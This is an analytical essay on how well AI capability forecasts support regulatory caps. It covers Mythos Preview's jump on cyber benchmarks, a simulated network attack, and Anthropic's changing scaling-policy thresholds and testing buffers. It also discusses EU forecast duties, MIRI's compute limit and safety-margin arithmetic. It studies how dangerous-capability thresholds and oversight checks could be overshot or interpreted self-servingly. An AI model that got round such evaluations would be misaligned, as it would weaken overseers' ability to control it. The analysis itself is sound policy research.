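Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how far Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

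An analyst extending the trend line would have expected a model this good around November 2026 rather than in April. Suppose a regulator had set a cap at the level the trend would reach in October, thinking a six-month margin was enough. By Epoch's central estimates, GPT-5.5 would have stayed under the cap and Mythos Preview would have exceeded it.

Some commentators thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at security tasks. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to people testing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the first benchmarks used for the comparison were also nearly saturated. A developer who relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have underestimated the April version by several months of normal progress,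 and a safety margin for checkpoint testing has to cover that gap.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To carry out a cyberattack, an attacker must first discover a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in some software, and then develop an exploit, which uses the weakness to do something the software should not allow. The estimate of 7 months mostly describes exploit development, because most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure that ability. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploit development worried Anthropic more than discovery did.

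The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the defensive programme, and much more searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

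The results were different for curl, a widely used and unusually well-checked tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovering flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

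A forecast that "cyber ability" would stay on trend could therefore have been badly wrong about exploits but roughly right about discovery. A cap on cyber ability would have to specify discovery, exploits, or the combination before anyone could judge whether a forecast had succeeded.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how much the choice of measure matters. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

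Counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress before April, even though a model was already completing about half the steps on average. If the steps were equally hard and the model stopped at its first failure, the two averages would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on well-defended systems. It may also understate what Mythos Preview could do with more computation, because the model was still improving at the largest token budget the institute allowed.

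### A dated forecast that was too low

Epoch fitted its line to results that already existed, whereas Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast in 2025. They predicted that the best score on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity challenges, would be 55% or 66% by January 2026, depending on the software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each.

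This was three months after the date of the forecast, and Anthropic left out 5 of the 40 challenges for technical reasons, but these differences don't easily explain such a large gap. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that Cybench scores rose from 17% to 100% in eighteen months. A steady rise would have put the best score at about 86% in January, about 20 points above the more optimistic forecast.

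Alexander argued that progress in hacking had been fairly continuous, and that a badly chosen measure can make continuous progress look sudden. The Cybench results support his view, but they also show that continuous progress can be faster than a careful forecast predicts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen with their forecast.

### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its earlier models, using a method adapted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method relies on item response theory, described earlier, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them private, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

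Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives a ratio, and a ratio of 2 means that scores were rising twice as fast as before. Depending on the breakpoint, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by a forecaster who admits to having completely failed to anticipate the jump, gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

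| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio depends on very little data. With the break at Opus 4.6, the second line runs between just two models announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the same model in June instead of April, the second slope and the ratio would have been about half as large. Mythos Preview's score also has a large uncertainty, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and few could measure it precisely.

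The evidence for a jump is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates, from a reading of Anthropic's graph by eye, that the gain over Opus 4.6 was about 8 points, which would have taken about six months at the old rate. Anthropic also repeated its analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

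Another problem with using release dates is that a model exists before its release. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A cap applies as soon as a model exists, so a regulator who watched only released models would have learned about this one at least six weeks late.

### Whether a larger model should have been above the trend

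According to *Claude Mythos #3*, the departure should not have surprised anyone who knew that Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. A larger new model benefits from its size as well as from general progress since the last model. On this view, the score was about where it should have been, and the real break was that Anthropic had learned to make good use of a model that big.

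Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this explanation because its score was back on the old trend. A forecast that extended the steeper slope would have been too high. A trend line based on release dates mixes models of different sizes, so it will tend to predict too low a score for an unusually large model and too high a score for a smaller one that follows.

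It is less clear that training compute was unusual. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 FLOP. That roughly matches the long-run trend across all companies, although it could still be high for Anthropic. People also compare the model with different trends. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the model's score to Epoch's public scale and found that it broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend for the whole industry. By his account, Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points to possible errors in his conversion, so his finding is weak evidence on its own.

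Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to human research and says its AI models helped little. It bases this on interviews with the people involved. It gave outside reviewers more information but has not published the details. If researchers first found the advance on small models, as developers usually try to do, Anthropic could have foreseen part of its effect.

None of this settles whether Anthropic was surprised. *Claude Mythos #3* guesses that the timing and suddenness surprised even people inside the company, but offers no direct evidence. Anthropic writes that "early indications" during training suggested very strong general abilities. This worried the company enough to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic therefore had some warning before the model was finished, but those indications came after training had begun,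 which would be too late for a cap that forbids starting such a run.

The slope analysis measures a departure from a past trend, so it can't show how accurate any private forecast was. It also includes no prediction for the next model, and Anthropic says it does not know whether the faster trend will continue.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and the Epoch index

Seven months later, Anthropic released another model that beat the trend. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply to use Mythos.

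Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress. Epoch judged that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days.

A general index like this is easier to forecast than a single ability, but it is a weaker guide to what a model can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster could have predicted a score of 174 exactly and still been wrong about whether the model could do the job. If a cap covered the ability to replace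 a research employee, a regulator would need separate evidence that the index tracks that ability.

### Models that fell short

The best-known disappointment is the model code-named Orion, which OpenAI intended to be GPT-5. According to a December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on *GPT-5*, a web page that collects news about OpenAI's models, OpenAI had by then worked on the project for more than 18 months and carried out at least two large training runs. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and kept the name GPT-5 for a later model.

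The delay and the more modest name suggest that the model fell short of OpenAI's hopes, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI published no forecast of its scores. A run can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint if the lower loss improves performance on useful tasks less than the developer expected. Orion is therefore good evidence that plans for a large run can go wrong, but much weaker evidence about which part of a capability forecast fails.

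Public records probably make it look rarer than it is for models to fall short of forecasts. A company announces a model that beats expectations, but it can delay a weak one, rename it or never release it. Trend lines can also leave out weak models. Anthropic fits its trend only to models that set a new high for the company, so a model that didn't would be missing from the line. A regulator who used such a line to estimate forecast error would see many of the models that came out stronger than expected but few of those that came out weaker.

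The regulator would then set a wider margin than necessary and forbid some runs that would have stayed under the cap. To avoid this, it would need the forecast and the result for every large run, including those a company would rather not disclose.

### What human forecasters got wrong

Forecasters in the early 2020s mostly underestimated benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores models would reach by mid-2022. On MATH, the set of competition problems, they expected 12.7%, but the best result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but Chinchilla reached 67.5%.

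The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Some of the forecast error therefore came from this method as well as the model's capability. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, an independent forecaster used scaling laws to predict that it would score 79.4% on MMLU. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%. The forecaster used a two-step method like those described earlier, but also had to guess how much compute OpenAI had used, which OpenAI itself would have known. The guess was about a quarter of the figure that Epoch AI later calculated, which may account for some of the error.

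The forecaster called this prediction fairly accurate, with an error of 8.1%. A reader objected that it implied 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 gave only 13.6%, so it predicted about 50% more mistakes than the model made. Both calculations are correct. Near the top of a scale, a small percentage error in the score can mean a large percentage error in the failure rate, which may be what matters for a dangerous task. If scores on this test had been capped at 80%, the forecast of 79.4% would have allowed the training of a model that scored 86.4%.

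### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Forecasts of broad milestones are harder to score, because they take years to resolve and depend on definitions. The AI Futures Project is unusual in grading its own forecasts and publishing its revisions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop until it far surpasses people. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for this, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

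The first results showed slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so six months of predicted progress took about nine months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought was the poorer indicator. A preliminary update in July had also put the pace at about 75%, so the choice of averaging method changes the estimate as much as the newer data did. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

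During 2026 the group's expected dates moved closer:

| Published | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates became slightly earlier, and the group felt somewhat more confident |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

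The November change is the most striking. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported better models, more evidence and little change in timelines. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said that this was likely to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.

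The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the earlier finding that progress was behind schedule, because the grading compared many measured results with the scenario's predictions, while the November estimate concerns how much AI speeds up research at one company.

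METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. In April, Anthropic's staff had thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because testing ideas also takes compute. Anthropic also warned that its analysis covered only past progress, so it could not yet tell what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models.

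The AI Futures Project had felt more confident in August, but a single estimate then moved its central expectation by a year or more. A regulator who had based a cap schedule on the August forecast would have had to rewrite the schedule in November, possibly with training runs already under way. The dates the group revised have not yet passed, so the revision does not count as a missed forecast, and responding quickly to new evidence is not a fault.

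## How rules and proposals act without a reliable forecast

Existing rules have to work with poor forecasts. Anthropic has mostly relied on testing its models at intervals while they train. The European Union asks companies to estimate when their models will reach a new level of risk. MIRI proposes limiting training compute, which a developer can count before a run begins.

### Anthropic's testing intervals

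In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Each level had its own safeguards against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. The next level therefore worked much like a capability cap until Anthropic had the safeguards for it ready.

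Anthropic admitted that it might overshoot a dangerous level of ability, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious test for such an ability takes time and will probably require fine-tuning. It therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach that level.

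Suppose a model would reach the dangerous level at 100 units of effective compute. The tests would then trigger at about 17 units. In the worst case, staff test the model just before 17 units, find nothing, and test again just before 67. At that second test, the model's effective compute could still grow by about half before the model reached the dangerous level.

This works only if the buffer really is sixfold, and Anthropic could know that only by forecasting what a model could do with six times the effective compute. If the true buffer were threefold, the level would be at 50 units, and the model would be a third past it by the second test. Under the policy, staff would then lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them. Under a cap, that response would be too late because the model would already have passed the level.

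The 2023 policy also came closer than any later version to providing the forecast that a cap needs. Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's abilities, including the likelihood that it would reach the next level. But these forecasts were "not hard commitments" and were for internal use, to inform executives and the board.

The buffer lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary. By August 2026, it was listing possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned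 models.

The October 2024 version dropped the buffer. Anthropic would now run a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good way to measure them. The previous limit was three months, which the company said had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

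After each assessment, staff would make "informal forecasts" of how much the results might improve before the next one. Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judging risk, which implies that it could not yet rely on them. The forecasts would also come too late to help a developer decide whether to start the training run.

The 2024 version was well suited to poor forecasts in one respect, because uncertainty counted against the developer. Staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test.

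Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the informal forecasts and included a rule close to a capability cap. If a model needed stronger security than the company could provide, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it had that security in place. Staff would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and pause training if the new model became as capable.

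This limit is easier to apply than an absolute one because staff only have to tell whether one model is stronger than another, without knowing what level of capability is dangerous. However, Anthropic planned to compare models by effective compute, and models that match on a general measure like this can still differ in a particular dangerous ability.

### Thresholds that depend on judgement

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no single company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.

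The company also dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another of its reasons for the rewrite. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund came to view the new version more favourably because they prefer openness about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

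That incentive would be at least as strong under a cap. The more a developer stands to lose by crossing a threshold, and the vaguer the evidence, the more it gains by interpreting the evidence in its own favour.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky than those it has already covered. The policy has no fixed testing interval in effective compute, no numerical buffer and no forecast before each run. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

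Expectations about future models still matter for one threshold, automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow about 81-fold.

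In November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on a forecast. The company based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models, according to its filing for a stock market listing (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

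There are good reasons to let expectations count. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had not noticed a significant acceleration until after it happened. METR, which had access to the company's full August risk report, also calculated that the report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

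Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the November decision. As Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

The decision also did not require Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to respond with ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. A rough forecast may be enough to justify extra precautions like these, but a developer told to cancel a training run because of one would have good reason to dispute it.

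### The European forecast duty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. These companies can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code on severe risks. Under Measure 1.1, a company that has defined tiers for a risk must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

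For example, a company might define three tiers of cyberattack ability, with its best model in the first. It could then estimate a 20% chance of having a second-tier model within six months and a 60% chance within a year. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, so a regulator could check whether those safeguards are likely to be ready in time.

But the estimate covers the company as a whole, so a company planning two training runs of very different sizes does not have to say which is likely to reach the second tier. The company must finalise its safety framework, which contains the estimate, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Its first estimate could therefore come after training has begun.

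Measure 1.1 also sets no standard of accuracy, and the chapter treats information about companies' future plans as subject to change. This is reasonable for a first attempt, since penalties for missed forecasts would encourage companies to give ranges too wide to be wrong. The Commission could still keep each dated estimate and compare it with what happened, and after a few years it would have the record of forecast errors that is missing today.

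The code also requires testing during development. Companies choose and justify "trigger points" at which they run lighter tests. They can define these points by training compute, time, stage of development or the computation a model may use to answer. At a minimum, they must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

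In March 2026 a taskforce of companies that had signed the code discussed how to make the forecasts. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants considered combining companies' estimates into a regularly updated view of the whole industry.

Averaging companies' forecasts reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose five companies forecast the date of the same event, each with a standard deviation of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 5.4 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every company relies on the same public trends, the standard deviation is about 9.3 months. If every company overlooks the same new training method, averaging doesn't reduce the resulting error.

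An industry average can also hide when the first company will reach a tier, which is the date that matters most to a regulator. If five companies' actual dates are spread independently around the same expected date with a standard deviation of 12 months, the first company will reach the tier about 14 months before the expected date on average. The Commission would therefore need to see the individual estimates as well as the combined one.

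At its next meeting, in July, the taskforce discussed how information on models' real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information could help the Commission check old forecasts, but it comes too late to help decide whether a model should be trained.

Someone at the regulator also has to read the forecasts critically. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the Commission's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for enforcement. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff.

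### Limiting compute instead

MIRI's draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have authorities monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP. Developers would only need to calculate how much compute a run would use, not forecast what the model could do, and inspectors could check that figure.

MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous model, so it proposes a very low limit. By 2025 the largest training runs probably used more than 100 times as much compute as the limit allows, and even Google's PaLM would have been illegal under it.

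Developers have already trained many models with about 10^24 FLOP, so regulators can look at what those models do instead of extrapolating. But better training methods get more capability from the same compute, so both this evidence and a fixed compute limit become outdated.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for a more limited use of compute, only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. They consider it the best available measure for this purpose because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But it is an imperfect guide to risk, so they would use evaluations and risk assessments to determine which safeguards a model needs.

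A regulator can set a low threshold for a filter without doing much harm, because the developer of a harmless model that gets caught only pays for some unnecessary tests. A ban with a low threshold could keep harmless models from everyone, so it needs a much stronger justification.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to catch only the most advanced models, so it has to rise as training runs grow. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face its obligations. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and suggest updating it or adding criteria based on capability. A single compute figure can't serve both the EU's purpose and MIRI's for long, because MIRI's limit is meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach and has to fall as training methods improve.

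### How far below the estimate to stop

A forecaster who can estimate where a threshold lies, and how large the error might be, can calculate a safety margin. Let Ĉ be the estimated compute at which a model would cross the threshold. Suppose the error in log₁₀ of that estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The largest run with an acceptable risk of crossing is then

C_max = Ĉ × 10^(−zσ)

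where z depends on the accepted risk. It is 1.645 for a 5% chance of crossing, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

If σ is 0.3, the true value is within a factor of 2 of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. If σ is 1.0, it is within a factor of 10 equally often. The largest permitted run, as a fraction of the estimate, is as follows:

| Error (σ) | 5% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
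| 0.1 | 1/1.5 | 1/1.7 | 1/2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1/3.1 | 1/5.0 | 1/8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/6.6 | 1/15 | 1/35 |
| 1.0 | 1/44 | 1/212 | 1/1,230 |

Suppose the estimate is 10^27 FLOP and the accepted risk is 5%. With an error of 0.3, the developer can use about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a third of the estimate. With an error of 1.0, the limit is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is one forty-fourth of the estimate and less than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

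Both sizes of error are plausible. For a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues' method implied that an error of 0.1 in loss would more than double the size at which models begin to succeed. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so the error in compute would be more than fourfold, or 0.6 on the log scale. Errors could be much larger when a forecaster applies one company's results to another's models. In Ruan and colleagues' data, OPT models gained a quarter as much general ability from each tenfold increase in compute as Llama 2 models did. At those rates, OPT would need 10,000 times more compute to match Llama 2's gain from a tenfold increase.

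The same formula shows how much protection Anthropic's old buffer offered. A sixfold margin is about 0.78 on the log scale. With an error of 0.3, a model that stopped exactly where the tests trigger would have had only about a 0.5% chance of being over the level. In the worst case, a model would have reached nearly four times as much effective compute before staff tested it again, leaving a margin of only 1.5 and about a 28% chance of being over.

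It also shows which beliefs could justify MIRI's limit, although MIRI did not derive it this way. With an error of 1.0 and an accepted risk of 0.1%, a limit of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a central estimate of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Someone could therefore support the limit while thinking that the danger probably begins beyond most existing models, if they were very unsure of that estimate and very averse to crossing the threshold.

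Margins for very small risks are the least reliable, because forecasters have to estimate σ from only a few past errors. Suppose a forecaster's five earlier forecasts had a typical error of 0.3 and no tendency to be too high or too low. Allowing for the uncertainty in σ raises the margin for a 5% risk only from 3.1-fold to 4.0-fold, but it raises the margin for a 0.1% risk from 8.5-fold to about 59-fold.

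### Whether poor forecasts defeat a cap or lower it

Interest in limits on development has spread to large companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for an evidence-based debate about whether to put the most dangerous abilities off-limits. A limit on developing those abilities would still depend on forecasts.

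Critics can argue that poor forecasts make a cap unworkable. With an error of 1.0 and a 5% risk, a cap meant to prevent a future ability would forbid models of a size that people already use. Nineteen in 20 runs exactly at the limit would have been harmless. A run at a tenth of the estimate would be more than four times the limit, yet it would have an 84% chance of staying below the threshold. In practice, the cap would limit the size of training runs based on an estimate that nobody can check.

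Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company designed its own buffer, found it could not calculate the buffer, and dropped it 13 months later. It then also dropped its commitment to pause. A law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary policy, but developers would have the same incentive to argue that the regulator had set the threshold too low, and the regulator would have little evidence to rebut them.

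A supporter of caps can reply that the forecast error remains even if developers ignore it. If a developer trains up to the central estimate, the chance of crossing the threshold is 50%, whether σ is 0.3 or 1.0. A worse forecast is therefore a reason for a lower limit, as in MIRI's comparison with driving towards a cliff in fog. Developers would also have a strong reason to register forecasts and publish the results, since reducing σ from 1.0 to 0.3 would let them use 14 times as much compute at the same 5% risk.

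Existing models complicate both arguments. Suppose the estimate is 10^27 FLOP with an error of 1.0, but developers have already trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and tests show convincingly that it is below the threshold. The forecaster can then rule out every value below 10^26, and the largest new run with a 5% risk of crossing rises from 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^26. Critics are right that a margin calculated from the forecast alone can be far too strict. But the new limit is still only about 40% above the largest model tested, so with a poor forecast, a large jump would still exceed the 5% risk.

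This reasoning fails if the next developer uses a better recipe, because the earlier model is then weak evidence of what 10^26 FLOP can produce. It also requires tests that can convincingly show a model is below the threshold, and evaluators do not have such tests for some of the most dangerous abilities.

Supporters have the better case on the arithmetic, because greater uncertainty should lower the limit as long as crossing the threshold is much worse than waiting. But the calculation needs a central estimate and a margin of error. If no model has shown the ability before, forecasters have no earlier crossing from which to estimate either, and a regulator has to choose the limit by judgement, as MIRI does.

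With better forecasts, people who accept different levels of risk would also disagree less about how much compute to allow. With an error of 1.0, a person who accepts a 5% risk would allow 28 times as much compute as a person who accepts 0.1%, even if they agree on every fact. With an error of 0.3, the first person would allow less than three times as much. Some of the apparently deep dispute between supporters and opponents of caps may therefore come from poor forecasts.

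Regulators could also choose rules that rely less on long-range forecasts. Amodei proposes that US legislation include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. A related rule would limit the size of each step, for instance by allowing a new model at most three times the effective compute of the last model that passed its tests. Developers would then forecast only over a short range, as Krajewski and colleagues did successfully for benchmark scores.

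A limit on step size would reduce how far a developer could overshoot a threshold, but it would not prevent the developer from crossing it. If every model passed its tests, a series of threefold steps would eventually exceed any fixed level. To stop in time, the regulator would still need a margin below the threshold and tests that could detect when a model had reached it.
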